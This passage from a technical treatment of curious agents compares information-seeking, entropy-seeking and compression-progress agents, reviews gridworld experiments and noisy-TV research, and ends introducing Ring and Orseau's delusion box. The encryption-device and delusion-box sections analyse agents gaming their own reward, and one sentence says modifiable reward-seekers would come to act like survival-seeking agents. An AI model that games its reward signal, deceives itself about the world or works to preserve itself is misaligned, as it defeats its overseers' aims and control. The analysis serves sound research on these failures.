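The entropy of the weights can't fall below zero, so the agent can never expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior. For the box with two buttons and a lamp, the weights of the three environments had an entropy of 1.5 bits. Pressing blue first has an expected gain of 0.811 bits, and pressing red first has one of 0.704. Pressing both buttons, in either order, always identifies the environment, so the total expected gain is 1.5 bits. If the agent is in environment C, the red button will go on lighting the lamp at random. An entropy-seeking agent would keep pressing it because each press gives it 1 bit, while an information-seeking agent would gain nothing from pressing it again.

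Sometimes the agent can't eliminate all the entropy in its prior. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the eight-faced die is fair and spreads the other half evenly over all possible lists of 1,000 results. Each list is a hypothesis that the die is bound to produce those results in that order. Both halves give the same predictions for each roll, so the agent will never find out whether the die is random. Yet every roll has an expected gain of 1.5 bits, because the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the roll revealing a three-bit entry in a hidden list. The prior's entropy is 1,501 bits, and the agent can expect to learn 1,500 of them.

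This agent rolls the die 1,000 times just as eagerly as an entropy-seeking agent would, and its prior justifies doing so. What counts as noise therefore depends on the agent's hypotheses, and information-seeking protects against noise only if the prior doesn't make every random digit a fact to discover. Orseau and colleagues require the class of environments to be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This stops a prior from making every roll a fact to discover forever, because there are uncountably many infinite lists of die rolls and a prior can't give each of them a positive weight.

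Even a countable class can hold an unlimited amount of information. The universal prior, which assigns weights 2^(−K), has infinite entropy. To see why, imagine one world for each whole number n, in which a plaque displays n. There are 2^(k−1) numbers with k binary digits, and a program can specify any of them in about k + 2 log₂ k bits, using k bits for the digits and the rest to state how many there are. Leaving out constant factors, each such world has a weight of at least 2^(−k)/k², so all those with k digits together have a weight of at least about 1/k². Each world contributes about k times its weight to the entropy, so the group contributes at least about k × 1/k² = 1/k bits, and the sum of 1/k over all k is infinite.

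The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, as it must be for weights, but the sum of 1/k grows without limit. It reaches 7.5 at k = 1,000 and 14.4 at k = 1,000,000. Some numbers have much shorter programs, which gives their worlds larger weights and so only raises their contributions.

An agent with infinite prior entropy and an infinite horizon may be unable to compare plans. Reading the plaque digit by digit has an infinite expected gain, but so does waiting a thousand steps before starting. Leike and Hutter avoid this by giving the agent a finite horizon, which may depend on the current time step. With eight possible percepts, the agent can gain at most 3 bits per step, so every plan has a finite value.

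Leike mentions two alternatives to an end date for keeping an agent's total reward finite. One is discounting, which makes later bits count for less and also works for entropy-seeking agents. The other, which he credits to Lattimore, is a prior with finite entropy, but this works only for the information-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent can get 3 bits per step from a die even if it knows everything about its world, so no prior can keep its total finite.

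Squaring the universal weights and rescaling them is one way to make the entropy finite. Before rescaling, each environment contributes 2K × 2^(−2K) bits, which is never more than 2^(−K), so the sum is at most 1. The agent no longer needs a deadline or a preference for early bits, but it has a stronger bias towards simple worlds. For example, a world with a 20-bit program starts with a weight of 2^(−40) instead of 2^(−20), so the agent needs correspondingly more evidence before it believes in that world.

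### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

Orseau and colleagues proved two main results about learning. The first is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, judged by its own utility. Leike and Hutter state this for the class of all deterministic computable environments, where the value of the agent's policy converges with probability one to the best attainable value. They assume finite sets of actions and percepts, a normalised mixture, and a finite horizon computable from the current time step. *AIXIjs* states the result more broadly, for "general environments", which include noisy ones.

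The broader statement seems right, at least for simple horizons and a prior with finite entropy, though the argument here is only a sketch. Suppose the agent plans m steps ahead, carries out the whole plan and then makes the next one. The total information it expects to gain from all its plans can't exceed the entropy of the prior, say 1,000 bits. This total is an average over all environments, weighted by the prior. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 1/100. Since an expected gain can't be negative, the average total in the true environment is at most 100 times as large, or 100,000 bits. Because this total is finite but there are infinitely many plans, the expected gain from the best plan shrinks to zero with probability one.

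The benchmark is again an informed agent, which predicts percepts with the true environment but measures gain by the learner's weights. Its expected gain from any plan is at most the learner's expected gain from that plan divided by the current weight of the true environment. In a noisy world, an unlikely percept can reduce this weight, as when a coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes up tails. But the probability that the weight ever falls to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand, and with probability one it doesn't approach zero. The informed agent's best value therefore shrinks to zero along with the learner's, and so does the gap between them.

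The sketch doesn't cover the universal prior, whose entropy is infinite. For a fixed horizon m and finitely many percepts, another argument gives the same result: the weights settle as evidence accumulates, and the agent gains little information when they hardly change. Horizons that grow without limit are harder to handle, so the result's conditions on the horizon matter. A one-in-a-million chance of finding an archive of a billion bits gives an expected gain of about 1,000 bits if the agent's horizon is long enough to read it all. With infinite prior entropy, ever larger archives could keep the expected gain high even as they become less likely. An agent that revises its horizon at every step could also put off an experiment forever, such as the one with the sealed box.

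For a reward-seeker, strong asymptotic optimality means it eventually collects about as much reward as it could. In the sketch, both the agent's value and the benchmark go to zero, so the result means the agent eventually has almost nothing left to learn within its horizon. The result does not bound how long this takes, and Leike thinks concrete bounds on the speed of learning are likely impossible for classes this large.

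### Predicting the results of actions not taken

The second result concerns counterfactual actions, which the agent could take but does not. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict their results, and their work covers all computable environments, including noisy ones. The formula for the value shows why. It adds up the divergences of all environments from the mixture, each multiplied by its weight, and no divergence is negative. The true environment's own term can therefore never exceed the total:

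weight of the true environment × divergence of its predictions from the mixture's ≤ value of the plan.

If the best plan has an expected gain of 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 1/2, the divergence is at most 0.002 bits for every plan, including those the agent will reject. By a standard inequality, the mixture's probability for any outcome is then off by less than 3 percentage points. As the expected gain of the best plan goes to zero, the errors for all plans within the horizon go to zero together. If one button lights the lamp half the time, the agent learns that the probability is 1/2, even though it can't predict individual flashes.

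AIXI has a weaker guarantee, which covers only the value of its own policy. Suppose that the only remaining possibilities are the two equally likely versions of environment B, which disagree about the blue button, and that a lit lamp gives the maximum reward. AIXI can then press red forever. An information-seeking agent presses blue, because blue is worth 1 bit to it and red is worth 0.

AIXI's ignorance does no harm in this example, but it does in the world used in Orseau's impossibility proof, where action α becomes the better choice after AIXI has stopped trying it. An information-seeking agent, like an entropy-seeking one, does not settle for the familiar action β. If it still has doubts about α and can resolve them within its horizon, it has a reason to try α again.

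The dogmatic prior is much less effective on an information-seeking agent for the same reason. The threat of "hell" keeps AIXI from deviating, but uncertainty about whether the hell is real gives an information-seeking agent a reason to deviate. If the hell has 99 per cent of the weight and the next percept after a deviation always shows whether it is real, deviating has an expected gain of about 0.08 bits on that question alone. The agent may well put off deviating while it can still learn more by obeying, but once it has nothing left to learn that way, deviating has the higher expected gain.

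The guarantee about counterfactual actions applies to plans that start from the agent's present history. If the agent burned a letter unread, two environments that differ only in what the letter said may now assign the same probabilities to the results of every possible plan. Their relative weights then stay fixed, so the agent will never know which is true. Orseau and colleagues therefore claim that the agent learns the true environment in the sense that it can predict what its actions would lead to, though it may not identify the program that generates its world.

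## Gridworld experiments with three knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent with the universal prior can't be run on a computer, because the prior covers infinitely many programs, but one that chooses among a limited set of hypotheses can. Orseau and colleagues tried their information-seeking agent on toy problems in 2013. Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs*, describes a larger test and presents its results as the first comparison of such agents in "non-trivial settings". He, Leike and Hutter published the main results in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The software runs Square-KSA, Shannon-KSA and the information-seeking agent in the same maze, with code that differs only in the utility function. A later copy of the software, *Roger the robot :)*, also runs the experiments with Inq, a reward-seeker with added curiosity.

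### The maze, the models and the planner

The maze is a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves one tile or stays where it is. Its percept shows which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and whether it has received a reward. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The tile looks empty until the dispenser gives a reward. The dispenser is the only source of randomness in the standard maze. A knowledge-seeking agent treats a reward as just another percept.

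Aslanides gave the agents two kinds of starting beliefs. In the location model, the agent knows the whole layout and knows that there is exactly one dispenser, but not where it is. It has one hypothesis for each tile that is not a wall, all with equal weight. The dispenser gives a reward 75% of the time, so if there are 50 such tiles, an agent stepping onto its first one expects a reward with probability 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015. A reward rules out the other 49 hypotheses, a gain of 5.6 bits of information. If there is no reward, the tile's weight falls from 0.02 to about 0.005. The average gain from the step is 0.096 bits.

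In the tile model, which the thesis calls a factorised Dirichlet model, the agent doesn't know the layout and keeps a separate record for every tile. It recognises a wall with certainty as soon as it stands next to one. For an open tile, it estimates the chance of a reward as 1/(n + 2) after n visits without one, which gives 1/2 before the first visit, 1/3 after one and 1/4 after two. The agent learns nothing about other tiles from a reward on one, because the model allows for several dispensers.

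The agents plan six steps ahead. Five actions over six steps make 15,625 possible sequences, even before counting percepts, so the software estimates the best plan by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the planner runs 600 simulations. Each simulation plays out six steps using percepts drawn from the agent's model, and updates a copy of the agent's beliefs along the way. Without these updates, an information-seeking agent could not foresee any gain. Within a simulation, the planner favours actions with a high average utility so far, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

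To save time, the software scores each simulated step of the information-seeking agent by the negative of the weights' remaining entropy instead of by the drop in entropy. This makes the agent more impatient than its definition requires. Over six steps, a bit gained at the first step improves all six scores, while a bit gained at the last improves only one. According to the thesis, the shortcut leaves the agent's choices unchanged because the entropy before the first step is the same for every plan, but this holds only when plans are one step long. The impatience does no obvious harm, and it would keep the agent from putting off the sealed box forever.

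### The noise tile

In one experiment, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the start that produces percepts uniformly at random from a large set. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay to watch the tile instead of exploring the maze. The information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

The noise tile works like the fair eight-sided die. Every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to the tile's percepts, so Bayes' rule leaves the hypotheses' weights unchanged, and the information-seeking agent prefers even the 0.096 bits from an untried tile. The other two agents stay on the noise tile because each percept from it is very improbable.

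Even simple noise can stop the entropy-seeking agents from exploring. In the 50-tile example, the percept on an untried tile has an entropy of only 0.112 bits, because the agent is nearly sure that nothing will happen. A tile that tossed a fair coin would give Shannon-KSA 1 bit at every step, about nine times as much. Square-KSA would also prefer the coin, scoring it at −0.5 and the untried tile at −0.97. In a large maze with one rare prize, these agents would therefore stop at almost any source of noise.

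### How much of the maze each agent explored

The main comparison has no noise tile. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times, for 200 steps each time and always in the same maze, and measured the percentage of reachable tiles it visited. The table gives the average and standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
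| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The information-seeking agent comes first under both models, but for different reasons. Under the location model, an agent has nothing left to learn after the first payout, and only the dispenser remains unpredictable. Its payouts have an entropy of 0.811 bits, compared with 0 for every other tile, so the two entropy-seeking agents stay on it for the rest of the run.

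The information-seeking agent also has nothing left to learn, so all its actions are worth 0. The software breaks ties at random, so the agent keeps moving and sometimes reaches new tiles. At least part of its 11-point lead therefore comes from random steps it takes after it has finished learning. An agent that stood still when indifferent would know just as much but score lower. The large spreads also have little to do with curiosity, since an agent that finds the dispenser early stops exploring early. With 50 runs each, the lead over Square-KSA is only a little more than twice its standard error.

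The tile model is a better test of curiosity, because finding the dispenser does not reveal what the other tiles hold. The information-seeking agent visits over 90 per cent of the maze in the first 100 steps and nearly all of it in 200. Its lead over Square-KSA is now more than ten times the standard error. In a longer run shown in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, it finds the dispenser early, ignores it, and has discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

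The entropy-seeking agents also explore more under the tile model. An untried open tile has an estimated payout probability of 1/2 and so an entropy of 1 bit, more than the 0.811 bits of a dispenser whose payout rate the agent has learned. But each visit without a payout makes a tile more predictable, and its entropy falls to 0.811 bits after two visits and lower after three. A distant untried tile then becomes less attractive, because reaching it means crossing familiar tiles, while the dispenser provides 0.811 bits at every step. This probably explains why these agents leave more of the maze unvisited.

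### Results that depend on the software

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA score almost the same under the location model but differ by 14 points under the tile model. *AIXIjs* suggests that the planner may cause this difference. The planner divides utility by its possible range to balance average utility against the bonus for untried actions. For Square-KSA the range is 1. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one and set it at 1,000 bits, the utility of a percept with probability of about 10^(−301).

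This makes ordinary gains very hard for the planner to detect. A plan that yields 1 bit at every step scores only 0.001 higher on the scaled measure than a plan that yields nothing. If the planner has tried each of the five first actions 120 times, the bonus for each is about 0.23, so the planner spreads its simulations almost evenly over good and bad plans. The thesis also considers the opposite problem, in which a limit set too low makes the agent chase vanishingly small probabilities, but this seems less likely with a limit of 1,000 bits. The result therefore shows only that Square-KSA's utility is easier to plan with, not that it is better for exploring.

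The information-seeking agent's 98.8 per cent also depends on an approximation. Calculating the true entropy of its beliefs under the tile model would take too long, so the software rescales the tiles' estimated payout probabilities to add up to 1 and uses the entropy of the result. Suppose an agent has visited nine of ten open tiles once each without a payout. The estimated probability is 1/3 for each of those nine and 1/2 for the untried tile. If the agent then visits the tenth tile and gets no payout, all ten estimates become equal and the substitute entropy rises from 3.31 to 3.32 bits, even though the agent has just checked its last untried tile. On average, a first visit still lowers the substitute entropy, which may be why the approximation works well in this maze.

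Under the location model, both entropy-seeking agents collect more reward than the reward-seeker does with the same prior and planning settings. They end up on the dispenser because it is noisy, and it is also the only source of reward. But a reward-seeker that planned perfectly should do at least as well on average. Aslanides got a similar result when he increased the reward-seeker's planner from 600 to 2,000 simulations per move. He thought a programming error was unlikely but had no better explanation. Until someone explains the result, small differences between agents in this software deserve caution.

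### What a short list of hypotheses can show

The experiments clearly show the effect of changing only the agent's utility function. They also show how much an agent's curiosity depends on what its model leaves uncertain. Aslanides considered a model in which the agent knows the maze but not its own starting position. The agent can work out its position from a few observations of the surrounding walls, and then it has no reason to explore. He also considered listing every possible maze, but even a 6 × 6 grid with only two types of tile has 2^36 layouts, or about 70 billion.

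The location model has at most 100 hypotheses, far fewer than the universal prior. The information-seeking agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many can take a hundred times as long. The location model's entropy is also at most 6.6 bits, while the universal prior's is infinite. Two hundred steps in one small maze therefore can't test the theorems about what the agent learns in the long run.

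The noise experiment is also simplified, because every hypothesis already describes the noise tile as noise. The information-seeking agent can therefore ignore the tile without observing it. With a universal prior, the agent would first have to watch the tile until a hidden pattern seemed too unlikely to be worth looking for, and the gridworld experiment doesn't show how long that would take.

### The noisy television

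Researchers who build curious neural networks ran into the same problem. A network usually has no list of weighted hypotheses from which to compute entropy, so early designs rewarded the agent for observations that its network predicted badly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reward draws an agent to noise, where its prediction error never goes away. The paper calls this the "noisy TV problem" and cites Schmidhuber's work on curiosity and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Pathak and colleagues, 2018).

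Prediction error fails as a reward because random events keep producing it. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best constant prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A network that has mastered a predictable machine has an error of 0 there, so the coin always gives more reward. Like Shannon-KSA, the agent can't distinguish randomness from something it hasn't learned yet. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the fall in error, known as learning progress, which is zero for a coin once the network predicts 0.5. Other researchers rewarded the expected information gain about how the environment works, which is closer to what the information-seeking agent does.

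The problem remains relevant to agents built on language models. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, several recent methods described as curious do not measure surprise about the world. One from 2025, called Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards a model for the perplexity of its own answer, which is how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions. This resembles Shannon-KSA's utility, but it applies to the agent's output instead of its percepts. A model can therefore raise its score by writing unusual text, even if it learns nothing about its environment.

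Other systems come closer to seeking information:

- WorldLLM keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as observations come in. Its developers tried rewarding both prediction error and learning progress, and prediction error worked better because progress was hard to estimate.
- SENSEI trains a model of its environment and explores where that model is uncertain through lack of knowledge, as opposed to noise.
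- AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The shift in belief, or Bayesian surprise, becomes the reward for a search over further hypotheses.

Some recent work uses information gain or something close to it, and AutoDiscovery is the nearest match. But AutoDiscovery rewards the change in belief after an experiment, whereas the information-seeking agent calculates the expected change for every plan before choosing one. AutoDiscovery's gain also depends on beliefs elicited from a language model, which are not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.

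WorldLLM's result shows that prediction error can be a better choice than learning progress in practice. In an environment with little noise, most errors reflect something the agent can learn, much as Shannon-KSA learns well in a deterministic world. Learning progress is the difference between two estimates, and if both are unreliable, that difference can be mostly estimation error.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that few language-model agents count as curious, because most do not choose actions for what they expect to learn. This conclusion depends partly on their definition, which also requires that improvements outlast the model's context window, the limited text it can use at one time. They concede that a model can improve its predictions as observations accumulate in that window, and that this can be seen as a kind of Bayesian inference.

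They also propose a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. The tester offers an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task, then checks whether it prefers the most informative one and whether that preference disappears when the curiosity signal is switched off. The gridworld results suggest adding a noisy action to the choices, because an agent that seeks surprise may also pick the informative action when nothing noisier is available.

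## The agent that seeks better compression

A learner can have all the evidence it needs and still miss the pattern in it. The knowledge-seeking agents of the universal theory never miss it, because they have unlimited computing power and work out every consequence of an observation at once. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on a theory of curiosity for learners with limited computing power. His agent stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it, and earns a reward for the bits that each new description saves. It can therefore earn rewards by thinking about old data, which an information-seeking agent can't do. But it can also earn a large reward by arranging to describe its data badly at first and then finding a much shorter description.

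### A reward for saved bits

The agent in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) keeps its whole history in memory. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts some parts of the history from others, uses some of the agent's computing time to shorten the stored record. Each time it succeeds, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learner finds by trial and error which actions bring reward, and chooses those it predicts will lead to further savings.

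Better prediction means better compression, because a compressor can give short codes to events to which it assigns high probability. An event with probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits, so one with probability 1/8 needs 3 bits and one with probability 0.99 needs about 0.014.

This agent soon gets bored with both fully predictable data and pure noise. In a dark room, it quickly learns that every observation is the same and compresses its record to almost nothing, so it has no more bits to save. In front of a screen of white noise, it can't compress the record at all. A Shannon-KSA would watch the noise forever, but Schmidhuber's agent leaves both places to look for data with a regularity it can learn but hasn't found yet.

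What counts as interesting depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's agent also gives up on a pattern if finding it would take more computation than finding patterns elsewhere. He compares this to a listener who doesn't want to hear a song she has just heard ten times, or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely unfamiliar. An earlier statement of the theory, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007), calls interestingness the "first derivative of subjective beauty". Data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling.

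Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) presents the theory as an explanation of science, art, music and humour as well. The evidence for this wider claim is thin. The 2008 paper relies largely on anecdotes, such as Schmidhuber's own grin while learning to juggle, and on one line of experiments on visual attention. It also proposes a direct test, in which people would predict unfamiliar sequences and report whether they enjoy them most when their predictions improve fastest.

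### From prediction errors to information gain

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned a reward for prediction errors, which exposed them to the noisy TV problem. The reward assumed that a predictor with large errors would improve, which he later called optimistic. The assumption also fails when a pattern is too complicated for the predictor to learn.

In 1991 Schmidhuber rewarded learning progress instead. He added a second model that learned to predict how much the predictor would change, and the agent's reward was the expected long-term change. Noise hardly changed the predictor's parameters in the long run, and the second model could learn this, so noise would bring the agent little reward.

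In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber extended the idea to worlds that involve chance. As Schmidhuber describes their method, the reward was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities before and after an observation. The later information-seeking agent maximises something close to this, but it weighs every computable environment instead of using a single learned predictor. In 2005, Baldi and Itti used the same measure under the name "Bayesian surprise" and found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches.

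Schmidhuber points out that this divergence also measures the number of bits saved. In the example of the box with red and blue buttons, the agent pressed red and the lamp came on. The mixture had given that percept a probability of 3/8, so its code for the percept takes 1.415 bits. In environment B the lamp was certain to come on, so B's code takes 0 bits and saves 1.415. In C the probability was 1/2, so C's code takes 1 bit and saves 0.415. After the press, B has a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of 1/3, so the weighted average saving is 1.08 bits, which equals the information gain calculated earlier.

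The match fails when a learner considers too few kinds of pattern. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. Its digits look random to any simple statistical method, and mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that every finite run of digits occurs as often as it would by chance. A learner that only estimates digit frequencies therefore settles on 1/10 for each digit and loses interest. It needs about 3.3 million bits to store a million digits, although a short program can calculate them all. To find that program, the learner must search through programs, not just adjust probabilities.

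### One sequence, before and after

A smaller example shows where the reward comes from. An agent has recorded a lamp for 1,000 steps. The lamp was on at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 961, and off otherwise. At first the compressor finds no pattern and uses one bit per reading. Then it uses a very short code for "off" and a longer one for "on", because the lamp was on only 31 times. Later it finds the rule that the lamp comes on at the square numbers. The table assumes that a program for this rule takes 40 bits, and it includes the bits needed to state each regularity.

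| What the compressor has found | Length of the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 bits | None |
| The lamp is rarely on | about 209 bits | 791 bits |
| The lamp is on at square numbers | 40 bits | 169 bits |

The discovery about squares brings the smaller reward, although it explains the lamp completely. If the compressor had found the squares first, the reward would have been all 960 bits at once, because the total reward for a fixed record depends only on the first and last lengths. Once the squares are found, the lamp is boring, because the rule already predicts later readings.

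The agent made both discoveries without a new observation. It could have switched off its sensors at step 1,000 and still earned 960 bits by thinking. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing from thinking, because it has already drawn every conclusion the readings allow. If it considers only deterministic worlds, and the program for the true one is 40 bits long, it gains at most 40 bits in total, all while the readings come in.

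Information gain measures what the evidence has shown about the world. Compression progress also rewards the computation that a limited learner needs to make use of the evidence, and it grows with the amount of data that a rule covers. If the lamp had followed the same rule for a million steps, the Bayesian limit would still be 40 bits, but a compressor that began with one bit per reading could save almost a million bits.

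This explains why Schmidhuber can count pure mathematicians as curious. An agent with unlimited computation would already know the theorem, but for a mathematician, a proof can replace a long list of separate facts with one short explanation, even if it gives her no new evidence about which world she is in.

### A compressor with nothing left to work out

With unlimited computation, the agent would never get a reward for thinking about stored data, because the compressor would find the best description as soon as the data arrived. New percepts could still change which description is best. Whether that change counts as progress depends on whether the length of the new rule is counted as part of the description. The following calculation applies the definitions but is not one of Schmidhuber's results.

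The lit lamp saves 1.08 bits on average if the bits needed to state the rule are not counted, in which case progress equals information gain, but it saves nothing if they are. With a weight of 1/4, B takes 2 bits to name, which is already more than the 1.415 bits that the mixture's own code needs. C takes 2 bits to name and 1 more for the percept. This holds in general because the mixture's probability for a history h is a sum that includes w(ν)·ν(h) for every environment ν, so it is never smaller than any one of these terms. The mixture's code is therefore never longer than the code for an environment plus the data, and an unlimited compressor that starts from the universal mixture never makes progress when the rule's bits are counted.

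Schmidhuber assumes that computation is limited. He acknowledges that a universal reward-seeker would discover curiosity by itself wherever curiosity helps. But the discovery could take an enormous amount of computation, and an agent limited to, say, ten trillion operations per second has to use computation sparingly. He therefore wants to build curiosity in from the start, especially in agents that rarely receive an external reward.

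### The encrypted string

Limited computation also creates a loophole. In October 2009, Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute that later became MIRI, replied that science helps an agent compress its observations, but that the agent could do far better by building a certain device. The device would encrypt a very regular stream of zeros and ones with a secret key and later reveal the key.

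Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. The agent knows how the device works but not the key, so its compressor can't distinguish the encrypted string from noise and needs a million bits to store it. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so even at ten trillion keys per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁸ years. Then the device shows the key. With the key in the record, the compressor can replace the string with an instruction, perhaps 100 bits long, to encrypt a million zeros with that key. The record shrinks by about 999,900 bits. If the compressor also had to store a 10,000-bit description of the cipher, the first string would still bring a reward of about 990,000 bits.

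An ideal Bayesian agent that knows how the device works starts with 2¹²⁸ equally likely keys, so it can learn at most 128 bits about the key. It can work out the key from the encrypted string before the key appears. Each bit of the string rules out about half of the remaining keys, and after 150 bits it is almost certain that only one is left. The agent can then predict the rest of the string, and it learns nothing from seeing the key.

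The order of events matters a great deal to one agent and not at all to the other:

| Order | Compression progress | Information gain about the key |
|---|---|---|
| String first, then key | about 999,900 bits | 128 bits, all from the string |
| Key first, then string | close to 0 | 128 bits, all from the key |

The agent ends up with the same record and the same knowledge whether it reads the key or the string first. But if it reads the key first, the compressor can shorten the string as it arrives and never has a long description to improve. An agent that seeks compression progress therefore has a reason to stay ignorant for a while. This problem remains even if, as Orseau remarked, an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because the agent can correctly expect a large improvement in compression from a secret it set up itself.

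The device is also close to the best source of reward for such an agent. If storing unexplained data takes one bit per bit received, the agent can never save more bits than it has received, and the device lets it save over 99.9 per cent of them. A real discovery may give as much reward for a time, but the agent has to find it, and afterwards the data are boring. The device needs only a new key to produce another string. Schmidhuber puts the human sensory stream at roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, an agent could take in and decode a new million-bit string about every ten seconds.

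An information-seeking agent has much less reason to build the device. It would value a sheet of paper with 128 random bits as much as the million-bit string. Once convinced that the keys were random, it would value a new key no more than a roll of the fair die, unless it treated the keys in its prior as facts to discover.

One could cap the reward for each percept at the number of bits it contains. The key would then earn at most 128 bits. But the discovery about square numbers would earn nothing, because no percept triggered it, and the agent would lose its reason to think about old data. A better rule would have to distinguish a regularity that was hard to find from one that somebody had hidden on purpose, and the number of bits saved does not show the difference.

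### What Schmidhuber's work offers in reply

Yudkowsky objects to making compression progress an AI's entire utility function, which he recalls Schmidhuber proposing in a talk. The New Atlantis's live report of the talk (2009) covers the dark room, music, art and the change in the number of bits, but mentions no such proposal. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems given from outside, and he presents curiosity as an aid to that. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only be useful, and expressly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

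If the agent also has an external task, using the encryption device takes time that the agent could spend on the task. How well this protects the agent depends on the relative size of the two rewards. A task worth 1,000 bits would not draw the agent away from a device that yields almost a million bits every ten seconds. The objection still applies to an agent with no other aim.

A 1997 design by Schmidhuber might resist the device better. Two modules proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results. A module could refuse a bet, but if it accepted and lost, it paid the winner. An experiment was therefore profitable only if it surprised an opponent that had agreed to bet. A module that had lost a bet on one encrypted string could refuse to bet on the next, so the device would probably stop being profitable. The design replaces the number of saved bits with a harder test, whether one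 learner knows something that another confidently gets wrong, but it does not make the pair seek important truths.

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) uses such cases to argue against simple designs that allegedly guarantee a good outcome, and recommends that AI systems learn human values in detail. The encryption device supports the argument against simple designs, since a goal that sounds like a love of science can be maximized without doing any science. It does not show that every simple measure of curiosity has this flaw, and information gain has a different maximum.

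### Interactivity

A recent proposal also rewards a learner for patterns that it can only just keep up with, but moves the target from the past to the future. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, consider an agent that is part of its environment, as a pattern of cells might be in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Such an agent is always smaller than its world and can't store a complete model of it. They propose that it should maximise a quantity they call interactivity:

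interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the bar means the program may read the past as input. Behaviour includes both what the agent receives and what it does. The difference is small if the agent's next 1,000 bits of behaviour will all be zeros, because both terms are small. It is also small if those bits will be fresh coin tosses, because both terms are about 1,000 bits. The score is high only when the future is complex in itself but easy to predict from the past.

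Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach is limited by its capacity and grows with it, and that an agent does worse if it stops learning. The proof for simple machines defines learning generously, as any change in the machine's internal state. A tape player that repeats 1,000 random bits from its past would therefore count as learning as long as the tape moves. It would also score close to 1,000, because the bits are complex on their own but a short program can copy them from the record.

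Because K can't be computed, the version they tested uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of itself, and the score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learner's. If those totals are 5 and 1 over a stretch of behaviour, the score is 4. The tape player would lose its advantage under this score once the predictor had learned to predict the tape, because the two errors would then be equal.

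In their experiment, the agent saw only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. One network chose the actions, and a simple linear predictor tried to predict them. A network made only of linear layers kept the score up by producing waves that slowly changed shape, so the predictor had to keep adjusting to follow them. Adding layers raised the score considerably, while widening them helped only a little. Networks with the usual nonlinear units did not keep the score up, and their actions showed no predictable structure.

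The agent had no outside world to learn about, so a high score could not mean that it had an accurate model of one. An accurate and final model would end the reward, because a copy that had stopped learning would predict as well as one that was still learning. An information-seeking agent has succeeded when it reaches that state, but an agent that seeks interactivity has to leave it, by moving to unfamiliar surroundings or changing its own behaviour so that there is again something to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues want this behaviour because they designed the task to test whether learning algorithms can keep adapting. They also suggest interactivity as an extra reward for exploring ordinary environments, but there the agent could earn it from changes in its own behaviour as well as from the world.

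## The delusion box and the agent that can be modified

Schmidhuber's agent can earn a large reward from a secret that it set up itself. In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied a more direct way to cheat, in which an agent uses a "delusion box" to write its own observations. They compared four kinds of agent and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking one would keep observing the real world. They then let the world overwrite the agents' code, and argued that a reward-seeker would come to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Most of their arguments are informal. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker is sound if the agent can work out everything the box will show, but it fails if the box can produce random observations and the agent seeks surprise.

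### A box between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box. At each step the inner environment produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes d, since each of its actions has one part that goes to the inner environment and another that programs the box. At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged. A program that always shows 7 would hide the world completely, while one that swaps black and white in a picture would hide nothing, because the agent can swap them back.

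The inner environment can't read the program. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as sure about the box as their arguments require.

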